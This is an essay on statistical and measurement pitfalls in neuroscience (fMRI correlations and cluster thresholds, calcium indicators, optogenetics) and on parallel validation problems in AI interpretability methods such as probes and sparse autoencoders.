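observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Vul and colleagues estimated that personality scales rarely have a reliability above 0.8, and fMRI measures rarely above 0.7. Even if a trait correlated perfectly with one region's activity, researchers should expect to measure a correlation of at most √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75, but many published correlations were higher.

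To find out why, Vul and colleagues contacted the researchers behind 55 articles and got details from 53. In 28, the researchers had calculated the correlation with the trait at every voxel, kept the voxels where it was high, and reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. Vul and colleagues call this the *nonindependence error*. They illustrated it with a weather station in Alaska whose temperature readings over ten trading days had a correlation of −0.87 with a set of stocks. They had chosen those stocks from 3,315 candidates because they happened to correlate with the temperature over the same days.

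They also simulated experiments with 10 people and 10,000 voxels of pure noise, and kept the voxels that correlated with an imaginary trait at *p* < 0.01. With 10 people, a correlation must exceed roughly 0.7 to pass that test, so the selected voxels were bound to show a high correlation, and they produced a convincing scatter plot.

This kind of selection can also create a false difference between groups. One study reported that activity in the insula, a region deep in the brain, correlated with jealousy in men (0.88) but not in women (−0.03). The researchers had picked that spot because it correlated with jealousy in men, which biased the correlation upward for men but not for women.

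Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, replied that searching the whole brain for correlations is a valid, single-step way to find regions related to a trait. They read the survey as asking only how people plotted their data afterwards. They accepted that the plotted correlations were inflated, but estimated from Vul's data that this was by only about 0.12. Nichols and Poline (2009), in a commentary on the article by Vul and colleagues, thought it overstated the case and that specialists already knew the main points.

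Vul and colleagues agree with their critics that a properly corrected search can show that some correlation exists, but they object to its reported size. They have the better argument on that point. The estimate of 0.12 depends on comparing the suspect correlations with published correlations from sounder analyses. But in small studies, correlations below about 0.5 often don't reach significance and so tend not to be published, which means that the sounder figures are probably too high as well. A simple fix is to choose the voxels with half of the data, or by anatomy, and measure the correlation in data not used to choose them.

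### False clusters in resting brains

In a reply to their critics, which Discover described in *The Voodoo Strikes Back*, Vul and colleagues identified another mistake, involving thresholds for clusters of voxels. They considered it more serious than the nonindependence error and knew of only two papers that had made it, but problems with clusters turned out to be much more widespread.

Researchers use clusters because the Bonferroni correction treats neighbouring voxels as independent and so discards many real effects. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* explains that two neighbouring voxels are less likely than a single voxel to pass a threshold by chance. A program can therefore apply a fairly loose threshold to each voxel and accept only groups of adjacent voxels above a minimum size. Setting that minimum requires a model of the typical size of clusters produced by pure noise.

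Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested these models on real scans of 499 healthy people at rest. They ran 3 million group analyses on random selections of these people, as if they had been doing a task. There was no task, so any effect of one was a false positive. With the familywise error rate set at 5%, about one analysis in 20 should have found an effect. Tests of single voxels stayed within that limit, but tests of clusters in three common programs often far exceeded it. *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015), a preprint by the same team, reports rates of up to 60%. The main cause was an assumption that the similarity between voxels falls off with distance along a bell-shaped curve. In real brains, distant voxels are more alike than this curve predicts, so noise forms larger clusters.

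A *permutation test* avoids the assumption. To compare two groups of people, the program shuffles everyone between the groups at random, reruns the analysis and records the size of the largest cluster. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large clusters get when group membership means nothing. A cluster in the original data counts as significant if it is larger than 95% of those recorded. The shuffled data contain the same patterns of scanner and brain noise as the original data, so researchers don't have to model them. In the study by Eklund and colleagues, this method kept the false-positive rate close to the intended 5%.

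The press claimed more than the evidence supported. *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (Neuroskeptic, 2016) collected headlines claiming that a software bug could invalidate 15 years of research. Nichols asked the journal to correct sentences that had encouraged this reading. Discover (2016) reported that the journal at first refused, so he posted the corrections on a public comment site.

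Specialists argued about the details. The developers of one program, SPM, held that the results supported their method as long as the first threshold for each voxel was strict enough. The developers of another, AFNI, replaced the bell-shaped curve with one that has a longer tail. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in a commentary on *Cluster failure*, pointed out that error rates also depend heavily on the voxel size researchers choose when aligning the scans. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, responded to critics with further tests of task designs and of noise from the body. None of this makes the old cluster results reliable as a group, because a published cluster could have come from a strict setting or a loose one.

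### Seventy teams, one dataset

In 2020, Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues published a study in which about 70 teams analysed the same fMRI scans of people doing a gambling task. Each team gave yes-or-no answers on nine hypotheses about particular brain regions, and the teams disagreed widely on most of the hypotheses. The study became a standard citation for the claim that an fMRI result depends on who analyses it.

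Taylor and colleagues think this misses half of what the study found. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues also compared the teams' statistical maps before any threshold was applied, and found that a large group of the maps were strongly correlated. Most teams saw similar patterns at different strengths. If one team's statistic for a region is 3.1 and another's is 2.9, a threshold of 3 counts only the first as significant, even though the two nearly agree. Thresholds also exaggerate small changes in the data. When Taylor and colleagues removed one person from a group of about 47, the number of significant clusters fell by 25% in one case and rose by 18% in another. They recommend showing weaker results faintly on the map instead of hiding them.

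The similarity of the maps is reassuring about the software, but it doesn't show whether new volunteers would produce the same pattern, because all the teams started from the same scans. The disagreement still matters for readers who rely on the yes-or-no answers in published papers.

### What researchers repaired

fMRI came out of this period as a better instrument. Tests of single voxels had held up in 3 million analyses designed to expose them, and researchers had working alternatives for clusters and for biased correlations. They also had a fixed measure of quality: anyone can run a new program on resting scans and count its false positives. But this check arrived when the method was about 25 years old, even though it needed nothing except ordinary scans and a lot of computing.

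The older literature is harder to correct. A reader can't work out the true size of an inflated correlation from the published article, because the bias depends on the noise and the number of voxels searched. Correcting it requires reanalyzing the original data, which may no longer exist. Reverse inference is a separate problem that no correction can fix, and small samples caused further problems that took longer to emerge.

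### Dead salmons in artificial networks

Interpretability researchers can also run thousands of tests at once, and their methods can also find things that aren't there. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, use "dead salmon" for a case in which someone applies a full analysis to a system known to lack the relevant mechanism and still gets an explanation. (Their account of the original is a little loose. They describe voxels that predicted social emotions, whereas Bennett and colleagues compared photographs with rest.)

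For their demonstration, they took BERT, a 2018 language model, and replaced all its weights with random numbers, so it had learned nothing. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. Without correcting for multiple comparisons, they found directions in the activations that correlated with whether a review was positive. A probe trained on the activations also predicted sentiment better than chance.

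Correcting for multiple comparisons would remove the correlations, as it did for the salmon, but not the probe's success, which isn't due to chance. Random layers scramble the words of a review without erasing them, so the probe can still detect sentiment from a word like "awful". That information comes from the review rather than from anything the network learned.

Other methods have similar problems. Julius Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that saliency maps can still look plausible after the model's weights are randomised. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on randomly initialised transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, and got features that looked interpretable. So finding a sensible name for an SAE feature is weak evidence that the model learned the corresponding concept, because some of the apparent meaning may come from patterns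 in the input text.

Méloux and colleagues separate four ways for an explanation to fail:

- *Estimation error*: the result changes with the dataset or random starting point, or the researchers omitted a correction.
- *Misspecification*: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly.
- *Non-identifiability*: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- *A mismatch between measurement and claim*: for example, researchers show that a probe can read a property and conclude that the network computes it.

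The BERT demonstration combines estimation error with a mismatch between what was measured and what was claimed. Reverse inference has the same kind of mismatch, since it treats evidence that a brain region is involved in fear as evidence that activity in that region indicates fear.

### Testing against a randomised network

To guard against dead salmons, Méloux and colleagues propose comparing the trained network with null models. The researcher first scores the explanation on the trained network, for instance by the accuracy of a probe. Then they randomise the weights, train a new probe and score that, and repeat this *B* times. If *k* of the randomised networks score at least as high as the trained one, then

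p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

The smallest possible *p*-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, with 20 randomised networks, and about 0.01 with 100. This method resembles the permutation test, but it randomises weights instead of shuffling people between groups.

The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. In a larger test with 1,000 review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. When the probes identified parts of speech instead, only those on BERT's middle layers did significantly better than probes on the randomised copies.

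A claim about geography held up better. Earlier work had shown that probes can read a place's location from a language model's activations for its name. Méloux and colleagues repeated this with a small model, Pythia-160m. The numbers that represent each name before the first layer already explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. When the team kept these numbers but randomised the later layers, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer. The trained model's last layer did significantly better than that, so the trained layers contribute some knowledge of geography, but much of what the probe reads was there before the first layer.

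When a layer fails the test, the probe has found no clear sign of anything beyond what random layers would pass along, but the layer may still contain the information. A null model that randomises the whole network removes everything the network learned, while one that randomises only some layers tests what those layers add. Either is easier to find than a suitable null model for a living brain, and Méloux and colleagues note that some versions need no retraining of the network. Their own experiments cover only probes on small, older models, and they rely on other people's results for saliency maps, autoencoders and circuits.

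### When several explanations fit

Comparison with a randomised network can show that an explanation reflects something the real network learned, but not that it is the only explanation that fits. Méloux and colleagues illustrate the difference with a tiny network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either A or B is 1, so the output always equals X.

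Suppose a researcher ablates B by setting it to zero. The output still equals X, so the circuit appears to consist of A alone. Another researcher ablates A and concludes with equal justification that the circuit is B alone. Both explanations are perfectly accurate on ordinary inputs, and both should easily beat a randomised network, which is unlikely to copy its input. Choosing the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple.

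Setting A or B to 1 while the input is 0 separates them:

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "A alone" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "B alone" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "A and B" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the explanation with both units predicts every output. The explanations agree on all ordinary inputs, so more data on those inputs would never have settled the question, and the researchers needed a different perturbation.

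Méloux and colleagues don't deny that the network may run one particular algorithm, even if the tests can't distinguish it from others. But they argue that a researcher who claims to have found that algorithm needs evidence that rules out the others. It is obvious which perturbations would provide this evidence in the tiny network, but a large one may have a backup pathway that works only on certain inputs, and nobody knows in advance where to look for it. Until someone finds a perturbation that separates the candidates, Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report every explanation that fits.

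## Calcium indicators and the teams that engineered them (1997 to 2026)

Like fMRI, calcium imaging measures neural activity indirectly, through the calcium that enters a neuron when it fires. But researchers can check how well the imaging signal tracks firing by holding an electrode against a cell while they image it. Engineers have made this check on successive versions of a sensor protein called GCaMP, which has improved greatly over two decades. Designers of sparse autoencoders have also produced new versions in quick succession, but they have nothing equivalent to the electrode to check them against.

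### How GCaMP turns calcium into light

A neuron keeps its internal calcium at less than a thousandth of the concentration outside. A spike opens channels in the membrane, and calcium rushes in. Janelia's *Genetically-Encoded Neuronal Indicator and Effector (GENIE) Project*, a 2015 plan by the team behind most of the later sensors, gives the typical rise as about 20-fold in under a millisecond. The calcium takes much longer to clear, so the rise lasts long enough for a microscope to detect.

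GCaMP has three main parts. Green fluorescent protein (GFP), originally from a jellyfish, is a barrel with a light-emitting group inside. Engineers rearranged it to leave a gap in the barrel, which makes it dim. On one side of the gap they attached calmodulin, a protein that cells use to detect calcium. On the other side is RS20, a short chain of amino acids (a peptide) that calmodulin grips when it is carrying calcium. A spike then has the following effects:

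1. Calcium enters the cell and binds to calmodulin.
2. Calmodulin grips RS20.
3. The grip changes the protein's shape and repairs the barrel, so GFP glows more brightly under the microscope's laser.
4. The cell clears the calcium, calmodulin lets go, and the glow fades.

Because the sensor is a protein, researchers can deliver its gene in a modified virus and choose which types of cell will make it. They measure its response as the change in brightness *F* relative to the resting brightness *F*₀:

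ΔF/F₀ = (F − F₀) / F₀

The response isn't proportional to the amount of calcium. To a good approximation it follows

response ∝ Cⁿ / (Kⁿ + Cⁿ)

where *C* is the calcium concentration, *K* is the concentration that gives half the maximum response, and *n*, the Hill coefficient, sets how steep the curve is. When *C* is far below *K*, doubling the calcium multiplies the response by about eight if *n* is 3, but by only four if *n* is 2. A steep sensor therefore exaggerates bursts of spikes compared with single ones, which makes it hard to count spikes from brightness.

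### From cameleon to jGCaMP8

Atsushi Miyawaki and colleagues described cameleon, an early protein sensor for calcium, in 1997. It joined calmodulin and a partner peptide to two fluorescent proteins of different colours. Calcium drew the fluorescent proteins together, which let more energy pass between them and shifted the colour of the light they emitted.

Junichi Nakai and colleagues made the first GCaMP in 2001 using only one fluorescent protein. According to *Fluorescent Indicators For Biological Imaging of Monatomic Ions*, the sensor's maximum ΔF/F₀ was 3.5, but the first protein sensors were dimmer than synthetic dyes and faded faster. GCaMP3, introduced in 2009, was four times as bright as GCaMP2, had three times its response, and gave a clear signal for a single spike.

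For GCaMP6, published in 2013, the GENIE team tested nearly 500 mutations and combined up to 11 of them in one sensor. Under favourable conditions, GCaMP6 could detect single spikes in living animals. In 2019, jGCaMP7 (the *j* is for Janelia) increased the sensitivity again and added versions with a brighter or dimmer resting glow for different kinds of experiment.

These sensors were still slow. According to Janelia (2023), earlier GCaMPs took about 50 milliseconds to start responding and then glowed for about 600, so several spikes often merged into one signal. Earlier experiments had suggested that the delay came from the binding between calmodulin and RS20. Another group had already made faster sensors (XCaMPs) by replacing RS20 with a different peptide.

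Zhang, Rózsa and colleagues followed this lead by testing 29 replacement peptides in GCaMP6s, the most sensitive version of GCaMP6 (*Fast and sensitive GCaMP calcium indicators for imaging neural populations*, 2023). Only 20 of the resulting proteins sensed calcium, and all 20 had a smaller maximum response than GCaMP6s, but several were much faster. The team chose a peptide from the enzyme endothelial nitric oxide synthase and worked to recover the lost sensitivity, which took four years in all. They released the resulting jGCaMP8 sensors in 2020, in sensitive (s), medium (m) and fast (f) versions.

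How much faster the new sensors are depends on the comparison. After a single spike in cultured neurons, jGCaMP8f reached half its peak brightness (the half-rise time) in 6.6 milliseconds, less than a third of the time taken by jGCaMP7f, the fast version of the previous generation. In the visual cortex of living mice, all three new versions had half-rise times under 5 milliseconds and were more than five times as fast as jGCaMP7f. Zhang and colleagues also claim a nearly tenfold gain over previous GCaMPs. *Precise calcium-to-spike inference using biophysical generative models* gives separate rise times from the output terminals of cells in the cerebellum: 18.1 milliseconds for GCaMP6f, 13.7 for jGCaMP7f and 3.1 for jGCaMP8f, which makes the newest sensor about four to six times as fast as the others. The ratios vary with cell type and temperature, but the order of the sensors stays the same.

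### The screening loop

The GENIE team starts from the sensor's crystal structure, a map of where its atoms sit, and picks positions where a change might affect the response. They replace the amino acid at each position with other amino acids, one at a time, and put the gene for each variant into rat neurons grown in a 96-well plate. Electrodes in the wells trigger a set number of spikes while a camera records the sensor's glow. The team measures the size and speed of the response and the resting brightness, then combines the best mutations and tests the new variants the same way.

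In December 2010 the team could test 0.99 variants a day. By October 2015 it could test 4.5, mainly because it delivered genes to the cells with electric pulses instead of viruses, used a liquid-handling robot, and replaced 24-well plates with 96-well ones. The assay cost about $6 per variant, excluding labour. For jGCaMP8, the team screened 813 variants in neurons over seven rounds, which would have taken more than two years at the 2010 rate and about six months at the 2015 rate. Only 19% of the variants gave a larger response to one spike than jGCaMP7f, but nearly half were faster, which suggests that speed was much easier to improve than sensitivity.

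Zhang and colleagues kept improving their equipment while they tested new sensors, and each change slightly altered the readings, even for old sensors. To avoid mistaking better equipment for a better sensor, they compared each new variant with GCaMP6s neurons from the same batch and expressed its score relative to theirs. A typical plate had eight control wells of GCaMP6s. If more than four of them failed, the team discarded the plate and repeated the test.

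A large response isn't enough to make spikes easy to detect, because the baseline fluctuates too. The sensitivity index d′ ("d-prime") takes both into account:

d′ = (mean peak − mean baseline) / √(½ × (variance of peak + variance of baseline))

If a sensor's brightness averages 100 at rest and 130 after a spike, with a standard deviation of 10 in both cases, d′ is 3. If the standard deviation were 30, d′ would be 1, although ΔF/F₀ would still be 0.3. With Gaussian noise and equal numbers of moments with and without a spike, a threshold halfway between the two averages would classify about 93% of moments correctly in the first case and 69% in the second. In cultured neurons, the d′ of jGCaMP8s for a single spike was about twice that of jGCaMP7s, the most sensitive earlier sensor.

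Even the variants that failed were useful as training data. In *Machine learning-guided engineering of genetically encoded fluorescent calcium indicators* (2024), Wait, Expòsit and colleagues trained statistical models on 1,078 variants from earlier screens and used them to predict how 1,423 untested ones would behave. When they made some of these in the laboratory, the models' accuracy was 0.75 for speed but only 0.56 for the size of the response. Many of the errors involved position 317. Every training example with a mutation there also had a particular amino acid at position 52, so the models attributed to the mutation at 317 a loss that depended on both. Wait and colleagues still found variants that were faster and gave larger responses than earlier fast sensors. They could do this outside Janelia, without repeating the original screens, because the data were public.

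### What the electrode added

Because cultured neurons are only a proxy for neurons in a brain, Zhang and colleagues also tested the sensors in living mice. They pressed a fine glass electrode against one neuron at a time in the visual cortex while imaging it, and recorded 159 cells across the three new sensors and jGCaMP7f. The electrode gave the exact time of every spike, so the team could see how the sensor's fluorescence changed in response to each one.

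The microscope took only 122 images a second, or one every 8 milliseconds. Because spikes fell at random moments between images, the team could line up many spikes, pool the images around them, and reconstruct the average response at a resolution of about 2 milliseconds. The new sensors could separate two spikes 20 milliseconds apart.

The same recordings provided ground truth for software that infers spikes from brightness, a step with much the same role as spike sorting. The software detected spikes better with jGCaMP8s and jGCaMP8m than with the other sensors, partly because their response is closer to proportional, with Hill coefficients of about 2 compared with 3.1 for jGCaMP7f. Other groups have used electrodes to calibrate sensors already in wide use. *Relationship between simultaneously recorded spiking activity and fluorescence signal* (Huang, Ledochowitsch and colleagues, 2021)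 reports such a calibration for mice bred to produce GCaMP6.

Better sensors also detected responses in more neurons. When Zhang and colleagues showed mice moving stripes, the median share of cells with a visible response was 45% with jGCaMP7f and 79% with jGCaMP8s. Some neurons in the visual cortex that imaging studies report as unresponsive may therefore have responded too weakly for the sensor to detect. With the more sensitive versions, the researchers also found more cells with little preference for a particular orientation. They think many of these are inhibitory cells whose spikes produce little light. The electrode recordings support this, since the new sensors gave about three times the response of GCaMP6s in such cells.

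### A team for the tedious part

Janelia set up GENIE because perfecting a sensor takes different work from inventing one. A first prototype can make an inventor's reputation, but testing the next 800 variants is repetitive and suits neither a doctoral thesis nor a short grant. "A lot of sensors kind of die in that space," the team's director, Glenn Turner, says in Janelia's *Unleashing the GENIE* (2025). The team has since applied the same approach to sensors for the chemicals that pass between neurons, screening nearly 4,000 variants of a GABA sensor and more than 9,000 of a glutamate sensor.

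Loren Looger, who led much of the GCaMP work, told Janelia that a single laboratory would have needed five times as long and five times the money, if it could have done the job at all. His estimate is untested and appeared in his former employer's own publication. Smaller groups have also made good sensors. *Genetically Encoded Green Fluorescent Ca2+ Indicators with Improved Detectability* (Ohkura, Sasaki and colleagues, 2012) presented two from Nakai's own line, confusingly named G-CaMP6 and G-CaMP8, which detected every individual spike in tests on brain slices. The large team's jGCaMP8 also depended on another group's idea of swapping the peptide. The large team's advantage was that it could try such an idea in hundreds of variants and then test the results in flies and mice.

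It also gave the sensors away. By October 2015, Addgene, a non-profit repository that sends DNA to laboratories, had received 792 requests for GCaMP6s. A fly carrying GCaMP6 was the most requested of 37,125 stocks at a large fly repository in 2013. Outsiders also tested and altered the sensors. Dynes, Yeromin and Cahalan (2023), in *Photoswitching alters fluorescence readout of jGCaMP8 Ca2+ indicators tethered to Orai1 channels*, attached jGCaMP8 to a calcium channel and saw its glow fall rapidly while the calcium level was steady. They traced the fault to the effect of light on the sensor and found a mutant that didn't have the fault. *Resolving synaptic events using subsynaptically targeted GCaMP8 variants*, from 2026, adapts the sensor to particular parts of the synapse.

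### Limits that screening did not remove

Faster indicators still tend to be less sensitive. *Design and mechanistic insight into ultrafast calcium indicators* describes a version of GCaMP6 fast enough to separate spikes arriving 100 times a second, but its signal is too weak to detect a single spike in the branches where neurons receive their input. jGCaMP8 improved both speed and sensitivity, but users still have to choose between its versions. jGCaMP8s gives the largest signal for one spike but fades more slowly than jGCaMP8f and reaches its maximum brightness after fewer spikes, so it is a poor choice for cells that fire rapidly.

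The sensors can also harm the cells that make them. Imaging requires a high concentration of the protein, and when a virus delivers the gene, that concentration rises about sixfold between the first month and the sixth. The sensor's calmodulin can bind to the cell's own proteins, which causes part of the harm. *Chronic Ca2+ imaging of cortical neurons with long-term expression of GCaMP-X* reports that jGCaMP7b built up in the nuclei of many cultured neurons, and that neurons with this sensor grew shorter and simpler branches. GCaMP-X has an extra segment meant to prevent the unwanted binding.

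In 2015, researchers at Janelia hoped that mice bred to carry the gene would avoid the problem, because they produce the sensor at a constant level and some had stayed healthy for ten months. Two years later, Nicholas Steinmetz and colleagues reported that several lines of GCaMP6 mice had abnormal cortical activity that resembled the brief discharges between epileptic seizures. Even accurate recordings from an affected mouse may be a poor guide to a normal brain.

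Voltage indicators respond to the electrical signal itself, rather than to calcium as a stand-in, and can detect changes too small to cause a spike. But they have to sit in the cell's outer membrane. According to the 2015 plan, the membrane around the cell body has room for about 10,000 sensor molecules, while the space inside holds about 10 million molecules of a calcium sensor. The voltage sensors of the time also changed brightness less than twofold, compared with up to 50-fold for GCaMP6. The team had already tested about 4,000 variants of one voltage sensor and planned to screen 100,000 more. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues still expected calcium sensors to remain the main way of imaging spikes in large populations. Several of them are named on a patent application for jGCaMP8, so they may have a stake in that prediction, but the limited space in the membrane is a physical constraint that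 faster screening can't remove.

### New autoencoders, old measures

Sparse autoencoders have gone through several designs in a much shorter time. The basic version learns its dictionary by minimising two quantities at once:

(error in rebuilding h) + λ × (|c₁| + |c₂| + |c₃| + …)

The first term rewards accuracy. The second pushes most coefficients to zero, leaving few items active, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. But the second term also shrinks the coefficients that should be large.

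Three designs from 2024 address this. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind, separates choosing which items are active from calculating how strong they are, and applies the penalty only to the choice. The gated SAE needed about half as many active items as the basic version for a similar error. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, drops the penalty and uses a TopK design, which keeps the *k* largest coefficients and sets the others to zero. The JumpReLU design, also from Google DeepMind, learns a threshold for each item, removes coefficients below it and leaves those above it unchanged.

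Researchers mainly compared these designs by their reconstruction error at a given number of active items. The trade-off between error and the number of active items resembles the one between speed and sensitivity in GCaMP, and the newer designs do balance it better. Reconstruction error is a fixed measure as long as everyone uses the same model and text. But researchers train SAEs to find items that correspond to something in the network, not just to reproduce activations they already have.

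Karvonen, Rager and colleagues tested whether the gains carry over to practical measures in *SAEBench*, a 2025 benchmark. They trained more than 200 SAEs of different designs and scored them on eight measures, including how cleanly the dictionary items separate different concepts and whether removing items can make a model lose specific knowledge. Better reconstruction and sparsity scores did not reliably improve the practical scores. The Matryoshka SAE, which forces small portions of its dictionary to work on their own, did slightly worse than other designs on the standard measures but much better at separating concepts, and this advantage grew with dictionary size.

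The GENIE team has faced this problem in its own field, where Turner describes prototypes that look good in biochemical tests and then fail in practice. Zhang and colleagues first screened about 5,600 variants as purified protein and found only 33 with both the speed and the response they wanted. They then chose the final sensors by how well they performed in neurons. SAEBench is a step towards that kind of test, but it still can't show whether an SAE has found the quantities that the network itself uses.

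Researchers can settle the equivalent question for GCaMP with an electrode, because it detects spikes by a separate physical mechanism and everyone agrees on what a spike is. For SAEs, one possible substitute is a network trained on a board game, where researchers know the position of every piece and can check whether the SAE recovers it. But the network may store the position in an unexpected form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in 2023 that a network trained on Othello moves represented whether each piece belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white. An SAE that correctly recovered this representation could have scored poorly on a test for black and white pieces.

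Researchers can ablate or steer a feature in any model. A failed prediction is strong evidence against an explanation, but a successful one may be equally consistent with several dictionaries.

Planted mechanisms are the closest equivalent to electrode recordings, because the researcher knows exactly what the network computes and how. But as with cultured neurons, the real system may behave differently. Zhang and colleagues could check how well their cultures predicted results in a living brain by recording spikes there with an electrode. Nobody has a comparable way to check whether an SAE that recovers a planted mechanism will also recover a large language model's mechanisms.

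## Optogenetics becomes the standard causal tool (2005 to 2026)

To find out whether an animal's action depends on a group of neurons, researchers have to change those neurons' activity, which a calcium sensor can't do. Current from an electrode excites most types of cell near the tip, as well as passing fibres, and drugs act far more slowly than neurons do. Optogenetics avoids both problems. Researchers add the gene for a light-sensitive protein to one type of neuron, then use light to turn those neurons on or off within milliseconds. The method became standard in about a decade, and researchers have since measured several unintended effects of the light. Interpreting the result of a perturbation can be just as hard in an artificial network, although the perturbation itself is much easier to make.

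### How light starts or stops a spike

The best known of these proteins, channelrhodopsin-2 (ChR2), comes from a single-celled green alga. It sits in the cell membrane and forms a pore that is closed in the dark. Blue light changes the shape of retinal, a molecule derived from vitamin A and held inside the protein, which opens the pore. Positively charged ions flow into the neuron, its voltage rises past the threshold, and it fires.

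Light can also silence a neuron. Halorhodopsin pumps negatively charged chloride ions into the cell, and archaerhodopsin pumps positively charged protons out. Either one makes the inside of the cell more negative, which moves its voltage away from the firing threshold. But according to *Two Decades of Optogenetic Tools* (Duan, Zhu and Gao, 2025), pumps are at least 1,000 times less efficient than channels, so they need strong, constant light. Newer silencing tools are channels for chloride or potassium. Another common method silences the target cells by using ChR2 to excite the inhibitory neurons around them.

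The light reaches every cell near its source, but it affects only the cells that make the protein. A modified virus usually delivers the gene for the protein, together with a stretch of DNA that switches it on only in certain types of cell. A more flexible system uses mice that make an enzyme called Cre in a single cell type. The virus carries the gene in a form that doesn't work until Cre rearranges it, so the same virus can target different cells in different strains of mice. Researchers can also shine the light on the far ends of neurons' axons, which selects neurons by where they connect.

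### Several groups and one alga

Francis Crick proposed controlling neurons with light in 1979, when nobody knew how to do it. In 2002, Gero Miesenböck's laboratory made neurons respond to light using three genes from the fruit fly, and Richard Kramer's laboratory published another method in 2004. In *From channelrhodopsins to optogenetics*, Hegemann and Nagel (2013) judge these systems too complicated or too slow but credit them with preparing neuroscientists for the idea.

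Hegemann studied how algae swim in response to light, and neither he nor Nagel was trying to build a tool for neuroscience. Hegemann's group had spent years failing to purify the protein behind the algae's response. In 2001, group member Suneel Kateriya found two promising gene sequences in a database. Nagel put the genes into frog eggs and showed that both made channels that open in light. Their 2003 paper showed that one of these channels, ChR2, also worked in human kidney cells, and suggested using it to control the voltage of other cells.

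Edward Boyden and Karl Deisseroth, then at Stanford, had been discussing ways to control neurons since 2000. Deisseroth obtained the ChR2 gene from Nagel in March 2004. In *The Birth of Optogenetics*, Boyden (2011) recalls that the first cultured neuron he tried, on 4 August that year, fired in response to blue light.

The resulting paper, *Millisecond-timescale, genetically targeted optical control of neural activity* (Boyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2005), measured how precisely light could control a neuron's firing. Under steady light, a neuron fired one well-timed spike, which peaked about 8 milliseconds after the light came on, and then fired irregularly. Pulses of 5 to 15 milliseconds worked better. When the team repeated an irregular series of pulses, more than 95% of the pulses had the same result both times, either a spike or no spike. Neurons could follow 5 to 30 pulses a second,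 but missed more of them at the higher rates. Neurons with ChR2 had normal electrical properties and died no more often than others, and cells with only the fluorescent marker never responded to the light.

Zhuo-Hua Pan, a vision scientist at Wayne State University, may have been the first to make neurons respond to light with channelrhodopsin. Scientific American's *He May Have Invented One of Neuroscience's Biggest Advances* reports that he did it in cultured retinal neurons in February 2004 and in the retinas of living rats by late that summer. He submitted a paper to *Nature* in November, but it didn't appear until April 2006, after two other journals had rejected it. One of those journals, *Nature Neuroscience*, later published the Stanford paper. Its editor told Pan that the papers were similar, but that his was about restoring vision while the other presented a new technology.

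The date of Pan's first experiment seems to rest on his own account, but his submission letter and a conference talk in May 2005 show that he had results before the Stanford paper came out. Boyden and Deisseroth were the first to publish, and they did much more to turn the protein into a general tool. Groups led by Hiromu Yawo, Stefan Herlitze, Lynn Landmesser and Alexander Gottschalk published similar work within months. With so many groups working on the same idea, someone would almost certainly have introduced optogenetics at about this time even without the Stanford group.

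### From cultured cells to hundreds of laboratories

Few biological discoveries followed at first, because researchers still had to deliver enough of the gene to cells deep in the brain, get bright light to them, and do both in a freely moving animal. They solved the lighting problem by running an optical fibre from a laser into the brain. Han and Boyden (2007) added a way to silence neurons using halorhodopsin in *Multiple-Color Optical Activation, Silencing, and Desynchronization of Neural Activity*, and Deisseroth's group published the same advance a few weeks later.

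ChR2 was easy to adopt because it needs only one short gene and mammalian brains already contain the retinal it requires. By 2011, a complete setup cost as little as a few thousand dollars, according to Boyden, and many hundreds of laboratories were using the tools. His group shared materials and instructions even before publication. The repository Addgene lists six DNA constructs under the 2005 paper by Boyden and colleagues. Laboratories could order viruses and Cre mice instead of engineering their own, and could use calcium imaging to watch the neurons they were controlling.

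A 2007 experiment on hypocretin neurons showed what optogenetics could add to recording. These neurons, a small group deep in the brain, are most active when an animal is awake, and people with narcolepsy have lost most of theirs. Recordings couldn't show whether the neurons' activity wakes an animal or merely accompanies waking. Electrical stimulation couldn't show this either, because it would also have activated the different cells mixed in among them.

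Antoine Adamantidis and colleagues, working with Deisseroth, used a virus to put ChR2 into the hypocretin neurons of mice and placed an optical fibre above them. They tracked sleep by recording electrical activity in the brain and muscles. While a mouse slept, they delivered ten seconds of brief light pulses and timed how long it took to wake. Pulses at 5 to 30 per second woke the mice sooner, but one pulse per second did not. Control mice received a virus without the ChR2 gene. The experiment showed that extra firing in these neurons is enough to hasten waking, though a mouse might still be able to wake without them. Colaço and Robins regard this study, rather than the 2005 paper, as the first hook experiment from Deisseroth's laboratory, because it showed that optogenetics could alter behaviour.

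### What else the light does

Light warms tissue, and warmth changes how neurons fire. *Thermal constraints on in vivo optogenetic manipulations* (Owen, Liu and Kreitzer, 2019) reports temperature rises of 0.2 to 2 °C with commonly used settings, enough to suppress firing in several brain regions. In the striatum, a region involved in movement, light alone made animals more likely to turn in one direction. Light alone can also increase firing. *Optogenetic Modulation and Multi-Electrode Analysis of Cerebellar Networks In Vivo* (2014) reports that five seconds of light raised the average firing rate of 20 cerebellar neurons from 47.5 to 54.4 spikes a second in mice without ChR2. Because the effect depends on the type of cell, researchers can't subtract a standard amount for heat.

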